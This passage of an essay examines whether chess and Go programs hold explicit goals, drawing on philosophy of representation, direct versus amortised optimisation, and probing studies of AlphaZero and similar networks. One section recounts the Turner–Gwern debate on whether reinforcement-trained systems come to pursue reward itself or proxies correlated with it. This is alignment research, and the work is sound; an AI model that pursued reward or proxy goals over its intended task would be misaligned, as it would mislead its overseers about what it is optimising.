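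*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) better explains why an internal goal should matter in new situations. It describes goals as representations that combine with one another and with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that regular stretching helps. Psychologists test whether rats have such goals by making an outcome less attractive or by moving the water in a maze. A rat that promptly stops going to the old place was probably pursuing the water, whereas one that keeps going there is acting out of habit.

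Abel and Ho also show why habits can't simply replace goals. A rat might learn one route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and another by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the two goals first and then plan a route.

### What "explicit" means in a network of numbers

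The word "explicit" is easy to apply to a line of code and much harder to apply to a network. In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), Dennett set two conditions for explicit representation. The system must contain a physically structured object, such as a formula, in "the functionally relevant place in the system", built from a set of elements that have an interpretation, and it must have some mechanism for reading that object. An explicit representation need not be conscious. Steiner, in *Mental Explicitness*, points out that most of the information in the visual system can never become conscious, and distinguishes representations *in* a system from representations *for* the system.

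David Kirsh argued in "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990) that explicitness depends on how quickly a system can use the information, rather than on structure alone. The numeral 5 represents the number five explicitly. The expression "the fifth root of 3125" represents it less explicitly, because the reader has to work it out, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still. Someone who has memorised the powers of five could recall the answer, so explicitness also depends on the reader. Kirsh counted information as explicit only if the system can access it in constant time, meaning within some fixed limit.

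Chandler doubts that timing matters much, because information is explicit once a system has extracted and used it. Program A fits this view, since the fact that Nc7+ wins the queen is implicit in the position until the search makes it explicit at depth three.

Every pass through program C's network uses the same number of layers, so if the network can find the best move at all, it finds it in constant time. The best move would then count as explicit in the bare position under the constant-time criterion. Kirsh's idea works better if explicitness is a matter of degree, measured by how much computation remains. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) defends a compromise of this kind, which keeps a structural requirement but lets explicitness vary continuously.

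A small example shows how information becomes more explicit inside a network. Layers consist largely of weighted sums, so the next layer can use at once anything that a weighted sum can read. Take the fact that a white knight attacks the black queen. A knight on c7 attacks a queen on a8 but not one on g8, and a knight on f6 attacks a queen on g8 but not one on a8. To read this from the input grids, one would give each knight square a weight $n$ and each queen square a weight $q$, and look for a threshold $t$, with the other pieces fixed, such that

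$$n_{c7}+q_{a8} > t, \qquad n_{f6}+q_{g8} > t, \qquad n_{c7}+q_{g8} < t, \qquad n_{f6}+q_{a8} < t$$

No such weights exist, because the two sums that must exceed $t$ add up to the same total as the two that must fall below it. The input contains the information, but a weighted sum of the input can't extract it. If a later layer contains a number that is high whenever a knight attacks the queen, a weighted sum of that layer's values can.

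Anyone looking for explicit goals in a network must also decide where to look. Chandler notes a widespread reluctance to count connection weights as explicit representations, because the system can't use the information in them for further reasoning. Cummins makes the related point that, in ordinary programs, what matters is what the system represents while it runs, whatever the program's text contains. For example, a program might have a rule to construct, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arose early in the game, it would keep constructing the goal of deploying its queen, though that goal appeared nowhere in the program's text. A network's counterparts to these run-time states are its activations, the numbers each layer produces for the current position.

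This distinction also applies to program A, whose code contains only a value for queens. In the fork position, its depth-three search also constructs boards without the black queen and scores them +3. Its depth-two search constructs no such boards but chooses the same move, so the program can choose that move with or without explicitly representing the outcome.

### The forms a goal can take

Someone looking for a goal inside a network also has to know what form it might take. Abel and Ho separate the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists separate syntax from semantics. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, the form is usually a number for each experience. The meaning is how those numbers rank different ways of behaving, and quite different numbers can produce the same ranking. A goal can also take the form of a logical statement that is true of the desired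 outcomes, or of a small program that computes rewards. Program A's piece values are numbers. Shannon's imagined entry, which records that a knight on c7 would attack both king and queen, is closer to a logical statement.

A system can assign a number to the queen without pursuing the queen as a goal. Abel and Ho discuss a classic result on intermediate rewards, which Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. A runner who gets a reward for every improvement on the previous day's time, and no penalty for slowing down, collects the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. The intermediate reward leaves the original goal intact if the penalty for each setback equals the reward for recovering from it.

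The same idea works in chess. Suppose program B gets a bonus after each half-move equal to the change in White's material count, so that taking the queen earns 9 points. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the count in position $s$, and let it be zero once a game has finished. A line of play from $s_0$ to a finished game $s_T$ with result $z$ then earns

$$z + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = z + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = z - \Phi(s_0)$$

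In the fork position $\Phi(s_0)$ is −6, so a win earns 7, a draw 6 and a loss 5, whatever White captured along the way. The program therefore ranks its moves as it did without the bonus. If the queen's value were 2 instead of 9, the totals would be 0, −1 and −2, in the same order. But if the search stopped after three half-moves, before any game had finished, the bonus would determine its move, and the program would play like program A. Whether the queen's value affects the program's moves depends on the process that uses it.

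Looking only for numbers might also miss a goal. Abel and Ho restate a theorem about rewards that depend only on the current state. Every finite environment of the kind that reinforcement learning usually assumes has some division of strategies into acceptable and unacceptable that no such reward can express. A network with a goal of this sort would have to hold it in some other form.

### Three tests

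These arguments suggest a working standard for saying that a network explicitly represents something:

1. **Reading.** A simple reader, such as a weighted sum, can recover the content from the activations.
2. **Dependence.** The network's output depends on the state that carries the content, so disrupting that state changes the output.
3. **Redirection.** Changing the content alone, and leaving the rest of the network's activity as it was, redirects the behaviour to suit the new content.

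The reading test combines Dennett's structured object with Kirsh's requirement that the information be ready for use. The reader has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the answer from the bare position. The dependence test reflects Dennett's other condition, that the system has a way of reading the representation. Without this test, a researcher might find information in the activations that the network never uses. The redirection test comes from Fodor's requirement that a state have effects that suit its content. Damage to almost any important part of a chess program will change its moves, but only certain changes will make it go after a rook instead of a queen.

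The value 9 in program A passes all three tests if one treats the program's memory as its activations. Anyone can find it there, the scores depend on it, and changing it changes which trades the program seeks. But this value applies to queens in every position. Only the boards and scores that the search constructs are specific to this fork. At depth three, lowering the +3 on the boards without the black queen would turn the program away from Nc7+, but each of those boards represents a whole position, and nothing in it marks the loss of the queen as the outcome to bring about. In program B with the bonus, the 9 is just as easy to find, but it fails the redirection test because changing it doesn't change any of the program's choices.

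A failed test is weaker evidence that content is missing from a network than from programs like these. The network may hold the same content in several places, so that changing one has little effect, or in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

A representation can pass all three tests without being a goal. Suppose a researcher changed a network's internal record of the black queen's position from a8 to h8, and the network stopped playing Nc7+. That record would pass the tests, but it would be what Fodor calls a belief. To find a goal, the researcher would have to change which outcome the network plays for without changing its information about the board.

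## How a program can aim at something it does not represent

Dennett thought the remark about getting the queen out early was justified because it helped to predict the program's play. Fodor thought it explained nothing unless one of the program's internal states had that content. Robert Cummins took a position between them in "Inexplicit Information". He agreed that people can usefully describe a system by a content it doesn't represent, but since something makes the queen come out early, he wanted to know how such a description relates to what the system does represent.

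He answers that a program can contain the information that the queen should come out early, and that this information can help explain its play, even though no symbol in the program has that content. He called this inexplicit information. He used "information" loosely, to include false information, and this advice is usually false.

### Four ways to bring the queen out early

Cummins described several ways in which an imaginary program called CHESS could have the habit of bringing its queen out early. In one of them, a general rule about its highest-rated piece makes CHESS construct the goal of deploying the queen while it runs. Cummins thought that Dennett's real example could well have been like this, because it is easy to write rules with unintended results. But he found the case boring because the goal is explicit, and a programmer who paused CHESS at the right moment could read it.

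Information can also be implicit in the order in which a program does things, which Cummins calls control-implicit information. His example is a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. When the program reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, because otherwise it would not have reached that instruction. Its memory need not contain a statement of this fact.

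In the chess version, the programmer is trying to hold the queen back. CHESS considers moves by its least valuable pieces first, and goes on to more valuable pieces only if it has found no acceptable move. But the programmer designed the test for acceptable moves mainly for the later stages of the game, and it favours aggressive moves. These are hard to find in the opening, so CHESS rejects the moves of one piece after another until it reaches the queen.

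For example, suppose a move passes the test if the piece that moves then attacks at least two enemy pieces or pawns. Both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, and White is to move. No pawn, knight or bishop move attacks more than one thing, and the rooks can't move. The queen can go to g4, where it attacks two pawns, or to h5, where it attacks three. CHESS therefore brings its queen out on the second move. If the programmer lowers the pass mark from two to one, CHESS attacks Black's advanced pawn with a pawn and never considers the queen. The habit of bringing the queen out early comes from the pass mark and the order in which CHESS considers the pieces, neither of which refers to the opening.

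Cummins calls information domain-implicit if it lies partly in the environment. Directions to his house might list only left and right turns and the number of junctions to pass, without giving his address. Someone who also had directions to his friend Paul's house would have to follow both sets, or trace them on a map, to tell whether the two men lived in the same place. Yet anyone who followed the directions to Cummins's house and ended up at the bus depot could fairly complain that the information was wrong.

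Cummins imagines that the program CHESS has rather poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents reply with moves that let CHESS protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. These replies play the same part as the streets in the directions, and against different replies CHESS would not bring its queen out. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal, but he still counts the habit as a flaw in the program because its tactics let good opponents draw the queen out in game after game. Nobody could find this flaw by reading the program without considering how opponents would play.

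Finally, CHESS might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that CHESS believes or represents this instruction, even though it is written explicitly in the program's text. CHESS simply executes it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. If CHESS runs on an ordinary computer, the program's text will be stored on a disk, but the underlying system, not CHESS, reads it. An engineer could also build the rule into the wiring, leaving no text to read.

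He denies that the instruction is a belief because CHESS can neither use it as a premise in reasoning nor revise it in the light of evidence. CHESS also represents where the pieces stand and that the game is at an early stage, and it can use these facts as premises and, if it is able to learn, revise them. Suppose CHESS brings its queen out early in fifty games and loses them all. A person who believed in bringing the queen out early could treat the losses as evidence against the idea, and could also infer that an opponent who shared the belief would soon bring out a queen. CHESS cannot make either inference, although its programmer can.

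The rubber band example makes instructions sound less important than Cummins thinks they are. Without instructions, a system could not act on its beliefs, just as Lewis Carroll's tortoise could not draw its conclusion. The system would also have no representations, because instructions construct them.

### Tacit representation and tacit desire

Dennett had a related idea, tacit representation, which he distinguished from explicit and implicit representation. A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it explicitly represents. In Spitzer's example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results, but it stores no rules of arithmetic. Its engineers designed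 its circuits to conform to those rules. If the calculator looked up its answers in a table, the table's entries would be explicit representations.

Spitzer describes a tacit representation as whatever structure gives a system its know-how. She argues that such structures should be called representations because they carry information and have the function of carrying it, which are the two conditions set by the philosopher Fred Dretske. One of her examples is the female cricket, which finds a male of its own species by his song. The cricket's hearing is tuned to the song's frequency, and each burst of song makes it turn and move towards the source. Evolution has given the cricket's body the function of reaching the male, and it needs no map or route to do so.

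Cummins would not call any of this representation, since no symbol has the relevant content. That disagreement is mostly about the word "representation", but Dretske's condition about function affects the chess cases. A calculator's circuits have the function of doing arithmetic, but when CHESS brings its queen out early because of the order in which it considers its pieces, nothing in it has the function of doing that. By Spitzer's standard, then, CHESS does not tacitly represent that the queen should come out early, unless it contains an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early.

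Chandler thinks the program has a tacit desire to get its queen out early, and that Fodor and Cummins were both wrong to treat this tendency as procedural knowledge. On his definition, a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about, but no internal state whose job is to call up the behaviour when circumstances are right. If it has such a state, the desire is explicit. Chandler leans towards the view that a trait's function is whatever past effect explains why the trait is still there. On this view, planets don't tacitly desire to follow Kepler's laws, because nothing selected them for doing so.

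The condition about internal states is hard to apply. Chandler mentions a fungus that strangles roundworms with a small loop, which it forms when a worm rubbing against it triggers an internal signal. He finds nothing like a desire among the fungus's internal states, yet the signal seems to play exactly the role that would make the desire explicit.

Chandler's treatment of the chess program has a bigger problem. He takes Cummins's example of the order of pieces and says that the program was designed to bring the queen out early. In Cummins's version, the programmer was trying to prevent this, and the early queen was a side effect. A side effect is not a function, so by Chandler's definition the program has no desire to bring the queen out early.

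The definition fits a trained network better. Training strengthens tendencies that lead to wins, so a network that tends to play knight forks probably does so because forks won games in training, partly by winning the queen. On Chandler's account, we could then say that the network tacitly desires to win, and perhaps also to win queens, without finding either goal in its activations. But this desire depends on the network's past. An exact copy of the network produced by chance would play the same moves in every position, but it would have no history of selection and so no desires. A tacit desire therefore explains why a network plays as it does, but adds nothing to what its weights already determine about its next move.

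### How winning turns into a preference for queens

A small calculation shows how training on wins alone can produce a network that goes for queens. Suppose a value network learns from games scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no draws. Players who are a queen ahead win 95% of these games, and players who are level on material win 50%. If the network gives the same value $v$ to every position a queen ahead, its average squared error on those positions is

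$$E(v) = 0.95\,(1-v)^2 + 0.05\,v^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dv} = 2\,(v - 0.95)$$

The error is lowest, at 0.0475, when $v = 0.95$, and is 0.05 at both $v = 0.90$ and $v = 1$. Training reaches the lowest point through small corrections, each proportional to the difference between the result and the current value. At 0.95, a win raises the value in proportion to 0.05, and a loss lowers it in proportion to 0.95. There are nineteen wins for every loss, so these corrections cancel out. By the same reasoning, the network learns 0.50 for level positions. The best value is always the average result, which is why Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's value output as an estimate of the expected outcome.

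Suppose a program always plays the move that leads to the position with the highest value. In an even game, it can take an undefended queen and reach a position valued at 0.95, or make a quiet move and reach one valued at 0.50. It takes the queen, and will do so whenever it can, although training rewarded only winning.

The preference then spreads to earlier moves. Suppose that, early in training, players who have just forked a king and queen in a level game go on to take the queen 80% of the time, and otherwise let it escape and stay level. The value of the forking position is then

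$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.86$$

As the players improve and always take the queen, this value rises to 0.95. The program can now choose the fork by looking only at the position immediately after it. A stored estimate like this is called a cached value. It records how well games go from a position, but not why, or how many were won, drawn or lost. On AlphaZero's scale, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a value of 0.90 could mean 95% wins and 5% losses, or 90% wins and 10% draws.

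In Cummins's terms, the output 0.95 is explicit information about the likely result. The advice to take queens is not explicit anywhere. If the network's only input is $q$, which is 1 for a player who is a queen ahead, −1 for a player who is a queen behind and 0 otherwise, then it can compute the three values as

$$v = 0.50 + 0.45\,q$$

The weight 0.45 serves much the same purpose as the 9 in program A, but it was learned in training and measures chances of winning. The network executes this formula but has no representation of it that it could reason about. Some of the information is also domain-implicit, because the 95% depends on who was playing. If the players had often blundered away their extra queen, the same training might have produced 70%.

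This simple network would take a queen even if doing so allowed checkmate on the next move, because its output depends only on $q$. A larger network, whose input includes the whole board, could learn that such captures usually lose and give them a value near 0. A program that followed these values would take queens in most positions, but not when the capture was a mistake. More accurate values would be enough to make the program seem to want the queen only as a means to winning, even if nothing in it represented the queen as a means to that end.

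Program C plays by its policy output alone, which stores the choice of move itself, something even further from the reasons for the move. Cummins compares a novice and an expert at repairing appliances. The novice wants the appliance to start, believes that it won't start if it is unplugged, and concludes that checking the plug would be a good idea. The expert just follows the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". The expert is faster, and the two are likely to make different kinds of mistakes. Cummins argues that they don't know the same thing, because the expert knows what to do and the novice has to figure it out. A policy network that has learned to play forks is like an expert whose rule is built in as an instruction, which in his view doesn't even count as knowledge.

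### Working out an answer and learning one

Beren Millidge draws a similar distinction for AI systems in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation as it arises. His standard example is a tree search, which builds a new tree of possible moves for every decision. An amortized optimizer learns from a large set of situations and their solutions, then responds to a new situation in one step. The word comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Learning takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all the system's later decisions, each of which takes little.

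For a game, let $U(s,a)$ be how good it is to play move $a$ in position $s$. The direct optimizer computes

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a\, U(s,a)$$

again for every position. The amortized optimizer starts with positions $s_i$ and good moves $a_i$ for them. Training chooses the parameters $\phi$ of a network $f_\phi$ to keep its errors $L$ on these examples small:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\bigl(f_\phi(s_i),\, a_i\bigr)$$

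In a new position, the system plays $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. The goal, $U$, does not appear in that formula or in the one for training. It mattered only in choosing the good moves used for training, so a network can pursue a goal effectively without computing how well any move serves it.

Millidge argues that, with enough computing power, a direct optimizer finds the optimal solution and may behave in ways unlike anything it has done before. A chess search, for example, needs only the rules and a great deal of time. An amortized player also needs millions of games to learn from, and more computing power only makes it a better model of the solutions in those games. If none of the players ever found a certain kind of queen sacrifice, a network trained to copy them would learn not to play it, but a deep enough search could discover it.

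Millidge expects the most capable systems to combine direct and amortised optimisation, as people seem to, acting mostly on autopilot in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the two methods as ends of a spectrum. AlphaZero, which combines search with a learned network, is somewhere in between.

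### Is AlphaZero's network only a cache?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued about whether such a mixture aims at winning. Their argument goes back to Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argued that reinforcement learning only uses the reward to adjust the network, mainly by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Training therefore need not produce a network that tries to get as much reward as possible, though many people had assumed it would. If a person presses a button to reward an AI for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the AI's ways of recognising and picking up rubbish, but it need not make the AI pursue button presses. Turner expected trained systems to pursue things that went along with reward in training, such as a tidy room. In 2023 he added a note that the essay was about methods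 that learn a policy directly from reward, without planning ahead.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner went further, writing that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an AI system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. Gwern objected in the comments that this ignored systems that plan, such as AlphaZero. Turner replied that AlphaZero doesn't aim at its reward either. He argued that its search relies mostly on the learned value output, so the whole system might be pursuing something that used to correlate with reward, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger".

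Gwern answered that the search corrects such errors because, with enough simulations, it reaches the real ends of games and scores them by the rules. In his view the network is only a cache for the search, a store of approximate answers that saves time, and adding a cache to a calculation doesn't change what it calculates. As evidence, he pointed to Go programs with this kind of search, which gave up stones or territory when ahead to make a win more certain, and took big risks when behind. A program aiming for territory would not have done this, but it makes sense for one whose search counts only wins and losses.

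The position in which taking the queen allows checkmate shows how the correction works. Suppose the network wrongly gives the position after the capture a value of 0.95 and gives the best alternative 0.50. The program takes the queen if it looks no further, but a search one half-move deeper finds the mating reply, which is scored as a loss under the rules. As the search returns to this reply, the average for the capture falls towards 0, and the program chooses the other move. The network still has its mistaken preference for the queen, but the engine as a whole does not act on it.

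Gwern is therefore right about the whole engine wherever its search reaches far enough. With a minute per move, at 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero could examine about 4.8 million positions. This is enough to find many short checkmates, but a tiny fraction of the $10^{120}$ lines of play that Shannon estimated. For most of a game, nearly all the lines it searches end in a value from the network rather than a finished game. If the network overvalued queens in positions where the bad consequences came thirty moves later, the search would usually miss them, and the engine would pursue the queen. Further training could correct the mistake, because the value output would have to fit the results of those games, but the engine no longer gets that correction once training ends.

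Turner and Gwern disagree partly about what counts as the target. Turner includes winning among the things that merely go along with reward, so he could accept that AlphaZero aims to win and still deny that it aims at reward. He counts a system as aiming at reward only if it would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. AlphaZero never faces this choice, because its reward in training is the result of the game, so chess cannot be used to test his claim about reward. We can still use chess to test whether a program puts winning ahead of material, and Gwern's argument gives a good reason to expect AlphaZero to do so when its search is on.

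In the discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner also proposed that a planning system is driven by reward if most of its optimization comes from the part that optimizes directly for reward. He thought AlphaZero failed this test because it was "still extremely good without the MCTS" (Monte Carlo tree search). That shows how skilled the network is, but not that the search adds little. Another comment there points out that a chess or Go program with enough search can beat the same network searching less. Silver and colleagues likewise found that AlphaZero got stronger with more thinking time.

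Turner has the stronger argument when the search is switched off. Program C then never calculates to the end of a game, so nothing corrects a mistaken preference for the queen during play. Calling the network a cache is also misleading here, because an ordinary cache returns answers that have already been calculated, while program C has to choose moves in positions that no search ever examined. Its choices there depend on how it extends what it learned, and they may differ from what a search would have found. A change in the rules of chess could make the difference much larger.

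Program C would be harder to classify if training had produced a search inside the network. Millidge considers this possible, because the best way to predict a good solution may sometimes be to work it out. He thinks, though he is unsure, that a powerful search would be hard to fit into a single pass, which has a fixed number of steps and cannot backtrack. Even a short search would need some internal record of moves not yet played.

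## What trained chess and Go networks represent

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from the results of games against itself. Nobody programmed it with concepts such as forks, pins or exposed kings, so it could have become strong by relying on patterns that chess players have no words for. To find out whether it did, researchers have to examine its activations, usually with a probe, a small model trained to predict a given property from them.

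### How a probe works

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for many human concepts. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of these came from Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation had separate scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether there is a fork or a pin on the board.

The researchers picked 100,000 games at random from an archive of human games and removed duplicate positions. They computed the value of each concept in each position and recorded the network's activations after each of its 20 layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, because a probe that always answered "no" would otherwise score well on rare concepts.

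The probe is a weighted sum of the activations $\mathbf{z}$ of one layer:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns this sum into a probability. Training picks the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that bring $g(\mathbf{z}_n)$ close to the concept's true value $c_n$ in each of $N$ positions. Leaving out a small penalty on $b$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\bigl(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

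The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, so the probe has to make do with a small share of the 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues then scored it on positions that it had not seen:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \bigl(c_m - g(\mathbf{z}_m)\bigr)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average value $\bar{c}$ scores 0. Yes-or-no concepts use a similar scale, where guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

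A probe's high score may have little to do with what the network learned. The concept might be easy to read from the board itself, or the probe might have so many parameters that it could fit almost anything. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the bare input, to see how much the network's layers had added. They also trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions. If a probe could do this, it could fit arbitrary labels, and its success with real concepts would be weak evidence that the network had learned them.

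Probing applies the reading test for explicit representation. If the probe's score rises from one layer to the next, the concept is becoming more explicit.

### When concepts appeared in AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained for a million steps, each on 4,096 positions. Many concepts started to become readable in the network at around 32,000 steps. From step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish 8's overall score. Simple concepts did not always come first. The bishop pair, which means that a player still has both bishops, is easy to see on the board, but *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that it became clearest only very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

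One of the concepts was whether a player can capture a queen. The probe for it improved steadily over the early layers, which fits the network's design, since each operation combines information only from neighbouring squares. The network can relate a knight on c7 to a nearby queen on a8 almost at once, but it needs several layers to relate a queen to a bishop at the far end of a diagonal.

Probes predicted other scores best at early layers. In well-trained networks, for example, their accuracy on Stockfish's threat score peaked at an early layer and was much lower later on. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses such information for further calculations and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The probes could hardly detect some concepts, many of them about pawns, at any layer.

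McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them it rated White too highly, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out a capture that is about to happen, because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. The probe seems to have picked up the capture from the network's activations, although it was trained to predict Stockfish's score. McGrath and colleagues had not searched for a striking case, since this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried.

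The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen any of these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly. In his view, the version at 64,000 steps evaluated attacks on the king better, and the 32,000-step version tended to undervalue its opponent's long-term sacrifices. The network apparently learned a general preference for material first and the exceptions later.

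### Using a concept in play

A concept that a probe can detect in a network may play no part in the network's choice of moves. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, therefore combined probes with tests of play. They studied versions of AlphaZero trained on Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Beginners learn a pattern called the bridge, in which two pieces are separated by two empty cells that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

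For each concept, Lovering and colleagues made 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random. As a control, they scrambled the boards by rearranging the cells of every board in the same way. The scrambled boards hold the same information as the originals but make no sense in Hex. If a probe did just as well on these, its accuracy would not depend on what the network had learned about the game, so they counted only the difference in accuracy between the original and scrambled boards.

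Lovering and colleagues tested play on boards where the program wins if it answers the opponent's moves as the pattern requires, and otherwise loses. By the end of training, the program passed these tests for the bridge and all the other patterns that help to connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests. The researchers suggest that it has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the outcome. The same would be true of Program B in a won position.

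The program's play began to improve before the probes' results did. Lovering and colleagues think that the search discovers a pattern first and the network learns it later by copying the search. If so, a program that searches can use a pattern before its network represents it. The study didn't test whether disturbing the representation of a pattern made play worse. A program could also pass all the tests for connecting patterns by following a single rule, to block any chain that is about to win, although the tested program's scores varied somewhat from one pattern to another.

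Go networks don't necessarily learn concepts in the order people do. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every move, and a single stone on the far side may decide whether they escape. Human beginners learn ladders early, but DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that taught itself Go, learned them late. Lovering and colleagues also note that ELF OpenGo, a similar program, only partly mastered them. A person can imagine the same two moves repeating until the chase reaches the edge or another stone. A network that combines information from neighbouring points has to carry it across the board in a fixed number of layers, which probably makes ladders harder for it than many ideas that people find more advanced.

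### A shuffled starting position

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a more recent network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six concepts, including knight outposts (squares where the opponent cannot easily drive a knight away) and control of the centre. For standard chess, they used an existing collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by concept.

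Lomasov and colleagues' best probes identified the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would get 50% on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues found a similar decline for threats, and their more modest explanation fits here too: the layers near the output have to select a move, which may no longer require a separate record of who controls the centre.

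Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, which keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so that memorised openings are useless. They collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, and tested how well probes trained on standard chess could detect the concepts in them. Accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with one kind of probe and from 79.6% to 67.9% with another. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts.

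That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Their abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but in their table of results it ranges from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with the smallest drop for control of the centre. A probe trained on standard positions may also have learned features of those positions that the network doesn't rely on. When Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on Chess960 alone, accuracy was often lower still, which they take as a sign that the network represents these positions less clearly. But 240 positions are very few for fitting a probe to a network that produces 1,024 numbers for each of 79 parts of its input. The network's play is better evidence that some of its knowledge doesn't carry over to Chess960, since it falls from grandmaster level to closer to amateur level.

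### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

Probes can find only what researchers look for, and may miss even that if the researchers describe it in the wrong terms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how Li and colleagues probed a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes made many errors in reading the board from the network's activations, while more powerful, non-linear probes got the error rate down to 1.7%. Other researchers later succeeded with linear probes by classifying discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white, which showed that the network did encode the board in a simple form. AlphaZero's input already distinguishes the pieces by current player and opponent, which may be one reason linear probes do well on it.

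Researchers can also start from the network and see which features it has. *Chessformer* (2026) does this with Maia-3, a chess network from a family that imitates human players. The researchers trained a second model, called a transcoder, to reproduce the network's internal calculations while using only a few features at a time. They then looked at the positions in which each feature was most active. Many features matched forks and pins, with the strongest activity on the squares involved. In the fork position, a fork feature might respond on c7, a8 and e8. But Maia-3 learned from human games, so it is weaker evidence than AlphaZero that a network will develop the concept of a fork by itself.

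Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations, and found such directions by comparing the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones from its search. They kept the directions that were unusual by the standards of human games and that a less trained version of the network could learn. Then they gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions. All four did better than they had before seeing AlphaZero's moves.

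Four players are a small sample, and they may have improved partly through practice. Still, the result suggests that human concepts cover only part of what AlphaZero's network represents. Using the same method, Schut and colleagues could read familiar concepts about the pieces with 95 to 99% accuracy. If having a concept of the queen means having a readable internal state that stands for queens across many positions, AlphaZero's network has one. This is unsurprising because its input marks every queen. Chess-GPT is a more demanding case because it sees only the written moves of a game. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Adam Karvonen showed in 2024 that it nonetheless represents the board and uses that representation in its calculations.

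### What a queen is worth to a network

The value of a queen is a harder case, because no input marks it. In program A, it is a number that a programmer typed in. Stockfish also had hand-written values, which its developers gradually replaced. In 2020, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, they added a small neural network that scores a position from basic inputs. They had trained it on evaluations of millions of positions from moderate-depth searches. The network raised Stockfish's playing strength by more than 80 Elo points. A program with an 80-point lead can expect to score about 61% against its rival.

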